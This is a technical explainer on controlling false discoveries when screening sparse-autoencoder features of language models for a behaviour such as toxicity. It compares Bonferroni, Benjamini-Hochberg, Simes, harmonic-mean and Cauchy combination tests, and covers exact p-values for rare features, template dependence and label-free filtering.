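# Controlling false discoveries when screening sparse-autoencoder features for a behaviour: harmonic-mean and Cauchy combinations compared with Benjamini-Hochberg

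## Screening features for a behaviour and the errors a screen can make

A language model represents text internally as long vectors of numbers, called activations, and people can rarely interpret a single number in them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as insults or a particular language, so researchers search the dictionary for features associated with a behaviour they care about. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE features among the interpretability methods it tried out in the model's alignment assessment.

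Screening features for a behaviour is a multiple-testing problem. A dictionary has thousands of features, so some will seem strongly related to the behaviour by chance. Geneticists face the same problem when they test hundreds of thousands of DNA variants for association with a disease, and several of their remedies also apply here. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) turns many test results into a list of discoveries. The harmonic mean p-value (HMP) and the Cauchy combination test (CCT) combine many results into a single test of a whole set. The choice among them depends first on what a team wants to claim.

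### The dictionary and the screen

Take the activation vector $x$ of a model at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing newer variants, an encoder computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of $h$, and the penalty drives most of those entries to exactly zero. Each column of $W_D$ is a direction in the model's activation space. A feature is one such direction together with its activation, the matching entry of $h$, on each input.

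The dictionary usually has far more features than the activation vector has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for the Qwen models with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features. A fixed rule keeps the 50 or 100 most active features on each token and sets the rest, well over 99% of the dictionary, to zero. A common smaller size is "16k", or $2^{14}$ = 16,384 features. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) used that size for Gemma-2-2B, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used 16k and 262k dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models.

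To screen a dictionary for a behaviour, a team collects prompts with a label (behaviour present or absent), runs them through the model and the SAE, records the activation of every feature on every prompt, and compares each feature with the label. The toxicity screen in *Qwen-Scope* is a typical case. For each language the researchers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and counted a feature as firing on a text if it was active at any token. They subtracted each feature's firing rate on clean texts from its rate on toxic ones and kept the features with the largest differences. A rule that flags a text when any of these few features fires then reached an F1 score above 0.90 on held-out English texts. (F1 balances missed toxic texts against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

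That screen uses no p-values, and it does not need them for building a classifier because the held-out texts provide the check. But a ranking always has a top ten, even when no feature in the dictionary tracks the behaviour. A team that wants to state an error rate for the screen itself has to test each feature. For example, *VFUSE* (2026), a study of protein models, tested each of 12,288 features against a virulence label with a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks between two classes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) report in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners find features by correlations, differences in class means or per-feature tests. All of these measure whether a feature is associated with the behaviour, which does not settle whether the feature represents it.

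### One p-value, and 16,384 of them

For feature $i$ the null hypothesis $H_i$ is that its activation has no association with the label. The p-value $p_i$ is the probability, if $H_i$ were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Equivalently, as Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, define it, $p_i$ is the smallest significance level at which the test would reject $H_i$. The property that every later calculation relies on is

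$$P(p_i \le u) \le u \quad \text{when } H_i \text{ is true.}$$

If the test is exact at every level, this holds with equality and the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. A true null hypothesis then has a 5% chance of giving $p_i \le 0.05$. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and many researchers accept a 5% chance of one when they test a single feature chosen in advance.

Let $L$ be the number of features in the screen, and suppose that none of them is associated with the behaviour (the global null hypothesis). With exact tests, the expected number of features with p-values below 0.05 is $0.05L$, or about 819 for $L = 16{,}384$. Dependence between features doesn't change this expected count, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations, but it can change the spread. If the features were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about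 28, so nearly every screen would return between 730 and 910 hits. If the features are strongly correlated, the count can vary much more, and a team that sees 1,500 hits can't conclude from the excess alone that some are real.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) retells a story the statistician John Tukey used to tell about chance findings. A young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 0.05 level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

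In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels (small volumes of the image) that appeared to respond, because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random, untrained weights. It correlates the principal components of each layer's activations on 300 film-review sentences with the sentiment of each sentence. Some components passed $p < 0.05$, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The correction was left out on purpose, and these weak correlations were not expected to survive one. The experiment tested principal components rather than SAE features, but the arithmetic of multiple comparisons is the same for both.

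Enkhbayar (2025) argued in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that a researcher who compares 32,000 SAE features with a sentiment label might find hundreds of apparent correlations, most of them possibly false. Enkhbayar also complained that interpretability researchers often pick features that look interpretable, or report correlations without saying how many they tried.

### Error rates for a whole family of tests

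The oldest error rate that multiple-testing corrections are designed to control is the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false rejection in the family of tests. If $V$ is the number of false rejections, the FWER is $P(V \ge 1)$.

The simplest way to hold it at a level $\alpha$ is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects $H_i$ only when $p_i \le \alpha/L$. For 16,384 features and $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is about $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$. The proof takes one line. If $L_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, then

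$$P(V \ge 1) \le E(V) \le L_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{L} \le \alpha.$$

Nothing in it requires independent features, and nothing requires all the null hypotheses to be true.

The table shows how the two numbers change with the size of the screen. Its last row covers a screen of all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with an SAE of 32,768 features for each layer.

| Features tested | Expected below 0.05 if every null is true | Bonferroni threshold at 0.05 |
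|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 205 | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 16,384 | 819 | $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 262,144 | 13,107 | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 917,504 | 45,875 | $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |

A team that examines all 28 layers and reports the best one has run the largest of these screens, regardless of the value it states for $L$.

Lehmann and Romano warn that with tens of thousands of tests, FWER control leaves little chance of detecting individual effects. For a roughly normal test statistic, the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features is about 4.67 standard errors from zero, against 1.96 for a single test. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, a team therefore needs a little under four times as many prompts. This is manageable when prompts are easy to write and label, but not when the model shows the behaviour only a few dozen times in all available transcripts.

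FWER control is weak if it holds the error rate at $\alpha$ only when every null hypothesis is true, and strong if it does so whichever of them are true. For example, a procedure could run one test of the global null at level 0.05 and, if that test rejects, declare all 16,384 features associated with the behaviour. This procedure has weak control because it errs 5% of the time when every null hypothesis is true. But if exactly one feature is associated with the behaviour, and strongly, the global test will almost always reject, and the procedure will then make 16,383 false claims. Bonferroni has strong control, as the proof above shows.

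Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need protection against even one error. In a screen of chemicals for drug development, their own example, a few false leads do little harm, but a large fraction of them would burden the next round of experiments. They proposed to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With $R$ rejections in total,

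$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\left(\frac{V}{R}\right), \quad \text{where } \frac{V}{R} \text{ counts as } 0 \text{ if } R = 0.$$

If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, so $V/R$ is 1 when the procedure rejects anything and 0 otherwise. The FDR then equals $P(V \ge 1)$, which is the FWER, so a procedure that controls the FDR also has weak control of the FWER. If some null hypotheses are false, $V/R$ can be far below 1 even when $V$ is above zero, so the FDR is at most the FWER and often much smaller. A procedure that controls only the FDR can therefore have more power than one that controls the FWER.

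The false entries that FDR control allows can mislead anyone who reads the list entry by entry. Suppose a toxicity screen returns 200 features, of which 190 respond to swear words and are clearly associated with the label. The other ten may be the subtle features that made the screen interesting, and all ten could be false while the false share stayed at 5%. FDR control applies to the whole list, not to a subset that someone picks out later. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of 24,576 features of GPT-2 Small, gives a related reason for preferring the Holm correction, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni with the same strong control, to BH. The plan was to read every significant feature against a written description, which made a stricter error rate for each one desirable.

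### Three claims from one screen

Suppose a team has screened 16,384 features for toxicity and wants to write down what it found. There are three sentences it might write, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- some feature in the dictionary is associated with toxicity;
- some feature in this group is, for instance one of the 40 features whose descriptions mention insults;
- this particular feature is.

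Each sentence is the negation of a null hypothesis. For any set of features $S$, let $H_S$ be the hypothesis that no feature in $S$ is associated with the label. The dictionary-wide claim is that $H_S$ is false when $S$ is the whole dictionary, in which case $H_S$ is the global null. The group claim is that $H_S$ is false for a set of 40 features, and the single-feature claim is that it is false for a set of one. If a feature is associated with the label, $H_S$ is false for every set that contains it, including the dictionary. But $H_S$ can be false for a set and true for a smaller set within it.

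The claim that at least one feature in the dictionary is associated with toxicity is a single hypothesis, however many p-values go into testing it. Its familywise error rate is therefore the type I error rate of one test, so a global test at level 0.05 is sufficient. Strong control would add no protection, because the claim can be wrong only when every null hypothesis is true, and weak control covers that case.

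Any procedure with weak control can also serve as a global test, which rejects the global null whenever the procedure rejects any individual null. Bonferroni does this when the smallest p-value is at most $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$, and BH does it when it selects at least one feature. BH, the HMP and the CCT can therefore all support the dictionary-wide claim. For that claim, the comparison between them depends on power and on whether each keeps its stated error rate when features are correlated.

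The correction for the group claim depends on how many groups the team tests and how it chose them. If the team fixed the 40 features before looking at the labels and tests nothing else, it again has one hypothesis, and even plain Bonferroni inside the group requires only one p-value below $0.05/40$, or 0.00125. If it tests 300 groups, it needs to correct across 300 hypotheses. If it chose the group because the p-values in it looked good, the correction has to cover every group it could have chosen.

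Genetic studies have long had the same layout. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, considered studies that group variants into sets such as genes, often tens of thousands of sets with a few dozen variants each, and test each set for association with a disease. They also wanted to test for any effect across the whole genome, with millions of variants at once. In a feature screen, a group of features corresponds to a gene and the dictionary corresponds to the genome.

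The single-feature claim is the hardest to support when the screen itself selected the feature. A team that chose one feature in advance can test it alone at the 0.05 level, but a team that found it by screening 16,384 features needs strong error control across all of them to keep the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%.

BH returns a list of features and controls the FDR for that list. The harmonic-mean and Cauchy combinations test a set of features as a whole. Wilson (2019) explains in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* that a combined test can pick up signals too faint to detect one at a time, but that its conclusion applies to the tests collectively. A combined p-value of 0.001 for the whole dictionary is good evidence that some feature tracks toxicity, but it doesn't identify which one.

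## From sparse activations to valid p-values

BH, the HMP and the CCT all start from a list of $L$ p-values and assume that each one is valid on its own. Valid p-values are hard to get for sparse features, because most of their activations are exactly zero and a screen needs p-values that are accurate down to a few in a million.

Let $A_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ on a prompt, reduced to one number (usually the maximum over the tokens), and let $Y$ be the label. The null hypothesis $H_i$ is that $A_i$ and $Y$ are independent. Each prompt is one sample. Its tokens share a topic and a label, so counting 200 tokens as 200 observations will make any feature for that topic look significant.

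### Three tests for one feature

The Mann-Whitney test in *VFUSE* is a rank test whose statistic is a rescaled AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random prompt with the behaviour has a higher activation than a random prompt without it, counting ties as half.

Fisher's exact test keeps only whether the feature fires. Suppose $n_1$ of $n$ prompts show the behaviour and the feature fires on $k$ prompts, $a$ of which show it. The one-sided p-value is the chance that $k$ prompts drawn at random would include at least $a$ with the behaviour:

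$$p = \sum_{j=a}^{k} \binom{n_1}{j}\binom{n-n_1}{k-j} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Unlike this test, the rank test can detect a feature that fires on every prompt but fires more strongly when the behaviour is present.

A permutation test works with any statistic, for example the difference in mean activation between the classes. The team shuffles the labels $B$ times, counts the number $b$ of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and reports

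$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the equally likely arrangements under the null hypothesis. Shuffling tests independence, which is a stronger hypothesis than equal means. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* that shuffling group labels also forces the two groups to have equal variances. A small permutation p-value can therefore come from a difference in spread.

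The rank test needs a correction for ties, because a sparse feature has zero activation on almost every prompt. For example, a feature that fires on 40 of 2,000 toxic texts and none of 2,000 clean ones has an AUROC of only 0.51, since nearly all comparisons are ties. The standard variance formula puts this result 1.1 standard errors from chance without the correction and 6.4 with it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below $10^{-12}$.

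A cut-off on AUROC would also discard this feature. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) report several features of this kind in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. One fired on 0.7% of events, and the target class was 8.5 times as common among its strongest activations as in the whole sample. They rejected it because its AUROC was 0.543, below the 0.75 they required for a primary candidate. AUROC measures how much of the class a feature separates, so a cut-off is reasonable for finding features that cover a concept but a poor guide to whether an association exists.

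### The smallest p-value a rare feature can reach

If every prompt on which a feature fires shows the behaviour, then $a = k$ and Fisher's sum has a single term, roughly $(n_1/n)^k$. With balanced labels this is about $2^{-k}$, so the feature needs 19 firings to pass the Bonferroni threshold of $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$ for 16,384 features. Eighteen firings give $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and 19 give $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$. If one of the firings is on a prompt without the behaviour, the feature needs 23 firings in total.

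The Qwen team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts for each language, so a feature must fire on about 1% of the toxic texts and no clean ones to have any chance of reaching significance. A feature for one uncommon slur may well fire too rarely, even if it fires only on toxic texts.

This limit also applies to the other two tests. With the activations fixed, shuffling the labels affects the statistic only by changing which of the $k$ firing prompts receive the behaviour label, since the prompts at zero are interchangeable. There are $2^k$ such assignments, all about equally likely when the labels are balanced and there are many prompts. The most extreme result therefore has a probability of about $2^{-k}$ under any statistic, including one that uses activation strength.

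Unbalanced labels change how many firings a feature needs to reach significance. If only 10% of prompts show the behaviour, six firings that all coincide with it are enough, because the p-value is then about $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$. A feature that fires only when the behaviour is absent would need about 121 firings.

A permutation test has a second limit, which comes from the number of shuffles. Its p-value cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the Bonferroni threshold takes $B = 327{,}679$ shuffles, or about 5.4 billion statistics for the whole dictionary. (Applying each shuffle to all features at once can calibrate the screen as a whole with far fewer.)

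Some teams drop the added ones and report $b/B$, which is zero whenever no shuffle beats the real data. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene is associated with the condition, and no correction can remove them. For 16,384 features and the same number of shuffles, the expected number is about 16. A single zero also makes the harmonic mean of the whole list zero.

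Exact tests on rare features are conservative. A feature that fires five times, with balanced labels, can't produce a one-sided p-value much below 1/32, so it never gives a false positive at the 0.01 level. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) describes this conservatism as typical of discrete tests. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* that the harmonic mean of discrete p-values can reject too often at some thresholds, even when each p-value is valid alone.

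### Why normal approximations fail far out in the tail

Software often replaces an exact calculation with a normal approximation. The table compares the two for a feature's firing count, assuming a large pool of prompts and one-sided tests without a continuity correction.

| Share of prompts with the behaviour | Prompts on which the feature fires | Of these, with the behaviour | Exact p | Normal p |
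|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 240 | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 50% | 19 | 19 | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |

For the common feature in the first row, the normal approximation is good enough for most purposes. In the second row, the normal p-value is too large by a factor of three, and the team loses a feature that the exact test would have kept. The third row is the dangerous case because the normal p-value is too small by a factor of more than 5,000, even though the absolute error is only 0.001 and would hardly matter in a single test at the 0.05 level. If all 16,384 features fired on ten prompts each and none were related to the behaviour, about 17 of them would pass the Bonferroni threshold on average, when the correct number is at most 0.05.

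Geneticists have met the same problem with rare diseases. *Saddlepoint approximations in binary genome-wide association studies* (2021) found the normal approximation valid at a level of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ when cases and controls were balanced, but severely unreliable when they were not. Ordinary transcripts are similarly unbalanced, because the behaviour being studied may appear in one conversation out of a hundred.

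Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, worked out what this kind of error does to a combined test. They study statistics of the form

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i\, h(p_i),$$

where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and $h$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The HMP uses $h(p) = 1/p$ and the CCT uses $h(p) = \tan\{\pi(1/2 - p)\}$. In both cases a few very small p-values dominate the sum. Yang and Xue prove that the chance of a very large $T$ approaches the sum of the chances that single terms are that large, provided that $h$ is well behaved and two further conditions hold. One concerns each p-value alone. With $q(u)$ for the p-value at which $h$ equals $u$, it requires

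$$\left| \frac{P(h(p_i) > u)}{q(u)} - 1 \right| \to 0$$

uniformly over the features and over the relevant range of large $u$. This is a condition on relative error, because $q(u)$ itself shrinks to zero. The other condition concerns dependence, and requires that two features very rarely take extreme values together.

The conditions are separate, and meeting the second does not ensure the first. Yang and Xue's Example 1 shows this with independent test statistics that have heavy tails, $P(S_i > x) = x^{-a}$ for $x \ge 1$, and an analyst who computes p-values as if the statistics were standard normal. The chance that a Cauchy-transformed p-value exceeds $t$ should shrink like $1/(\pi t)$, but it shrinks far more slowly, like $(2 \log t)^{-a/2}$. When $a = 2$, a nominal p-value of 0.001 corresponds to $S_i = 3.09$, and the true probability of exceeding that is 0.105. Among 16,384 independent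 features with no association, about 800 would pass the Bonferroni threshold, so no method of combining or correcting these p-values could give a trustworthy answer.

Example 1 is an extreme case, since real test statistics are usually averages, which become approximately normal as the sample grows, though slowly in the tail. For 2,000 prompts and a feature that fires on half of them, the classical Berry-Esseen bound on the absolute error is of order 0.01. This is thousands of times the Bonferroni threshold, so the bound is too loose to establish accuracy there. For equally weighted sums of $n$ well-behaved observations, Yang and Xue show that the relative error vanishes as long as the statistics grow more slowly than $n^{1/6}$ standard errors. The approximation may stay accurate further out, but this asymptotic result does not guarantee it. For 2,000 prompts, $n^{1/6}$ is only about 3.5,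 and a one-sided test needs about 4.5 standard errors to pass Bonferroni. For a rare feature, the relevant $n$ is closer to the number of prompts on which it fires.

Their simulations are more encouraging. With 400 independent tests, each using a normal approximation to a sum of 400 coin flips, the CCT rejected a true global null 4.9% of the time at the 5% level and 0.11% at the 0.1% level. But a fair coin corresponds to a feature that fires on half of all prompts, and few SAE features fire that often. *Evaluating the Cauchy Combination Test for Count Data* (2025), which used normal approximations to a skewed count distribution, advises caution with the CCT when the p-values are independent or only weakly dependent.

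For any feature with few firings, the practical choice is Fisher's exact test or an exact permutation distribution. Either takes little compute and removes the error in the third row of the table.

### Prompts that are not independent samples

Permutation tests assume that observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis, as Phipson and Smyth state. Teams often break this assumption by generating related prompts from templates, and using an exact formula for the p-value does not correct the problem.

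Suppose 2,000 prompts come from 40 templates, 20 for each label, with 50 prompts per template. A feature that responds to an odd phrase in one toxic template fires on all 50 prompts from that template and on no others. Fisher's test gives a p-value below $10^{-15}$. But only one template activates the feature, and a template chosen at random has a probability of one half of being toxic.

The remedy is to treat the template as the sample and shuffle labels among templates, but this reduces power. With 40 templates, a feature that fires on all or none of a template's prompts must fire on at least 14 of the 20 toxic templates, and on none of the others, to pass Bonferroni. With 20 templates, ten per label, there are only 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is $5.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and no feature can pass, no matter how many prompts the team generates from each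 template. If every template appears with both labels, the team can shuffle labels within templates instead, which loses much less power.

*VFUSE* shows how much related samples can matter. It grouped proteins by sequence similarity and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. For one early layer, the AUROC of a classifier on the raw activations fell from 0.722 with random splits to 0.592 with grouped ones. The paper describes no such grouping for its Mann-Whitney tests on single features, which found about 340 significant features at the best layer. Some of those features may reflect protein families rather than virulence.

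Prompt length causes a related problem. A feature has more tokens to fire on in a longer text, so if toxic texts are longer than clean ones, thousands of features can have a real association with the label that is unrelated to toxicity. Guo and colleagues divided their prompts by task, answer and length for this reason. When they pooled the prompts, differences between these groups typically accounted for most of a linear probe's coefficient. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length tests the more useful null hypothesis that the feature is independent of the label at a given length.

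### Filtering features before the test

Some features in a large dictionary never fire on the team's prompts. Their p-value is 1, and they make the correction stricter for the other features. They also cause problems for the CCT, which transforms a p-value of 1 to minus infinity, as *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) points out. It makes sense to drop them, along with features that fire too rarely to reach significance. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to gene-expression analysis, similarly recommends dropping genes with very low counts.

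Such a filter is safe if it does not use the labels. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, proved that when the null hypothesis is true and the samples are exchangeable, any filter statistic that does not depend on the samples' order is independent of the rank-sum statistic. The total number of firings is such a statistic. For Fisher's test, safety follows directly from the formula, which already treats $k$ as fixed. If 5,000 features fire on at least 17 prompts and the team tests only those, the Bonferroni threshold rises to $10^{-5}$, and with balanced labels 17 firings can now be enough to meet it.

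A good filter can add a lot of power. In leukaemia data with 12,625 genes, Bourgon and colleagues made up to 50% more discoveries by removing genes with low overall variance. Filtering on the overall mean reduced the number of discoveries once it removed more than a quarter of the genes.

Filters that use the labels can make the correction too lenient. Suppose a team ranks all 16,384 features by the difference in firing rate between toxic and clean texts, keeps the top 500, and tests them on the same texts with a Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/500$. If the ranking follows the p-values, the filter only loosens the threshold, making it 33 times too lenient. With independent features and no real associations, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 81%. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) explains that the correction is biased unless the filter removes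 true null hypotheses evenly across the whole range of p-values.

Some filters use the labels indirectly. Bourgon and colleagues describe one that sorts the samples into two clusters without looking at the labels and keeps the genes that differ between the clusters. If many genes differ between the classes, the clusters will match the labels. Toxic and clean prompts would probably form separate clusters in the same way.

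A team can use labels to select features on one set of prompts, then test them on another, correcting only for the features it carries over. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this with their neutrino model, and their leading feature had an AUROC of 0.913 on the discovery events and 0.911 on the new ones. They also chose the dictionary by how well it reconstructed the activations, without using concept labels.

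Even a filter that ignores the labels can change how the remaining p-values depend on one another. Bourgon and colleagues found little such change in gene-expression data but warn that it could matter for BH, whose guarantee rests on an assumption about that dependence.

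## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and the Simes test inside it

BH turns $L$ p-values into a list of features in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(L)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/L$, where $q$ is the FDR the team is willing to accept.
3. Reject the null hypotheses of the $k$ smallest p-values. If no rank meets its threshold, reject nothing.

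The table works through a screen of ten features with $q = 0.05$.

| Rank $i$ | p-value | Threshold $0.05i/10$ | Threshold met | $10\,p_{(i)}/i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.005 | no | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | no | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | yes | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | no | 0.171 |
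| 8 | 0.340 | 0.040 | no | 0.425 |
| 9 | 0.560 | 0.045 | no | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | no | 0.810 |

The largest rank that meets its threshold is 5, so BH selects the top five features. These include the top two, which miss their own thresholds, because BH selects every feature up to the largest passing rank. Bonferroni selects nothing because no feature has a p-value of 0.005 or less.

Benjamini and Hochberg justify these thresholds by estimating the share of rejections that are false. A team that rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most $t$ should expect at most $tL$ false rejections. Dividing $tL$ by the number of rejections gives a rough estimate of the false share, shown in the last column of the table. BH chooses the cut-off that gives the most rejections while keeping this estimate at or below $q$. A cut-off of 0.024 gives 0.24 expected false rejections among five,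 or 4.8%, while 0.041 gives 0.41 among six, or 6.8%, which exceeds $q$.

The cut-off therefore depends on the number of rejections. With 200 rejections among 16,384 features, it is $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$, 200 times the Bonferroni threshold.

### When the guarantee holds

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that BH keeps the FDR at or below $qL_0/L$ when the p-values are independent, where $L_0$ is again the number of true null hypotheses. A short proof shows where independence matters. Let $R_i$ be the number of rejections BH would make if $p_i$ were replaced by zero, so that $R_i$ depends only on the other p-values. BH rejects $H_i$ exactly when $p_i \le qR_i/L$, and in that case the actual number of rejections $R$ equals $R_i$. A false rejection adds $1/R$ to the false share. If $p_i$ is independent of the other p-values, the expected contribution of a true $H_i$, given those others, is

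$$\frac{1}{R_i}\, P\!\left(p_i \le \frac{qR_i}{L}\right) \le \frac{1}{R_i} \cdot \frac{qR_i}{L} = \frac{q}{L}.$$

Summing this over the $L_0$ true null hypotheses gives the bound. The inequality also holds for conservative p-values, such as those from Fisher's exact test on a rare feature.

SAE features are not independent, so $p_i$ can carry information about $R_i$. This tends to be harmless if a small $p_i$ usually comes with a long list, because each false rejection is then a smaller share of the list. But if small p-values for unassociated features tend to come with short lists, the false discovery rate can exceed its target.

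Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, turned this into a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the features with true null hypotheses. PRDS holds if, for each of these features, a higher test statistic never lowers the probability of any event that stays true when some of the statistics rise, such as all of them exceeding a given threshold. Under PRDS, BH keeps the same bound $qL_0/L$. One-sided tests with jointly normal statistics satisfy PRDS if the statistic of every unassociated feature has a nonnegative correlation with every other statistic. Features that are associated with the behaviour can be correlated with one another in any way.

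Two-sided tests are the usual choice when a feature might fire either more or less often in the presence of the behaviour, but they can violate PRDS even if every correlation is positive. Suppose feature A has no association with the label and feature B has a real one, and their normal test statistics have means of 0 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5. If A's statistic is 0, its two-sided p-value is 1, and B's statistic exceeds 3 in absolute value 88% of the time. A's p-value is small if its statistic is 3 or −3, which are equally likely. B's statistic is almost certain to exceed 3 in absolute value when A's is 3, but the chance is only 28% when A's is −3, because the mean of B's statistic is then 2.5. The average is 64%, so a small p-value for A makes a small p-value for B less likely.

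Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, showed that BH can exceed its target FDR in two-sided tests of correlated normal statistics, using a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. For about twenty years, most statisticians who worked on the question had believed that BH controlled the FDR in these tests whatever the correlations. In the counterexample, a single random factor pushes the statistics of the unassociated features, 96% of the total, in one direction and those of the associated features in the other. At $q = 0.01$, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 for all sufficiently large screens.

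That is a small violation, but larger ones exist. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed normal models in which BH at $q = 0.05$ has an FDR arbitrarily close to 0.063 with two-sided tests and 0.081 with one-sided tests. The one-sided construction needs negative correlations between associated and unassociated features. These figures are lower bounds on the worst-case FDR, though the models behind them are contrived.

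Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a correction that works under any dependence at all. The team runs BH with $q$ divided by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{L},$$

which is about 10.3 for $L = 16{,}384$, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.0049. This is expensive. The cut-off for a list of $k$ features is now $k/10.3$ times the Bonferroni threshold, so a corrected list of ten or fewer features contains nothing that Bonferroni would have missed. Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves considered the correction unnecessary in most cases. Without it, though, the only bound that holds for every kind of dependence is 10.3 times $q$, or 0.51.

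### A non-empty list is a Simes rejection

In 1986 R. J. Simes proposed a test of the global null that uses the same thresholds as BH. Its p-value is

$$S = \min_{1 \le i \le L} \frac{L\,p_{(i)}}{i},$$

the smallest number in the last column of the table, or 0.043 in the example. If the p-values are independent and uniform, $S$ is uniform too, so the test has exactly its stated error rate.

BH at level $q$ selects at least one feature exactly when the Simes test rejects the global null at level $q$. The Simes test rejects when $S \le q$, which means that $L\,p_{(i)}/i \le q$ for at least one rank $i$. Multiplying by $i/L$ gives $p_{(i)} \le iq/L$, so that rank meets its BH threshold. BH selects every feature up to the largest such rank, so it selects at least one. If $S > q$, no rank meets its threshold and BH selects nothing.

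A team that has run BH has therefore already run the Simes test. Statistical software usually reports BH-adjusted p-values, each of which is the smallest $q$ at which that feature would make the list, and the smallest of them is $S$. (The harmonic mean of the same p-values is never larger than $S$, as Chen and colleagues note, which is relevant to comparing BH with the HMP.)

The FDR equals the FWER when every null hypothesis is true. So if the FDR guarantee holds, a non-empty BH list at $q = 0.05$ is enough to claim, without a second test, that some feature in the dictionary is associated with the behaviour.

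This claim also requires less than the full FDR guarantee, because the error rate only has to hold when every null hypothesis is true. The counterexamples of Dobriban and Lei both include features with real associations, so they don't undermine it. Zhang's *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) lists as an open question whether the Simes test is valid for two-sided normal tests under every correlation matrix. Zhang proved that it is valid at sufficiently small levels for any fixed number of tests, at 0.05 for three tests, and at 0.05 for sufficiently large screens in which each statistic is correlated with at most a fixed number of others. But Zhang gives no numerical value for "sufficiently small" or "sufficiently large", so the two general results can't show that the test is valid for a particular screen of 16,384 features. With one-sided tests, negative correlation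 can push the error rate above its stated level, though Benjamini and Yekutieli report that the excess is very small for two normal tests.

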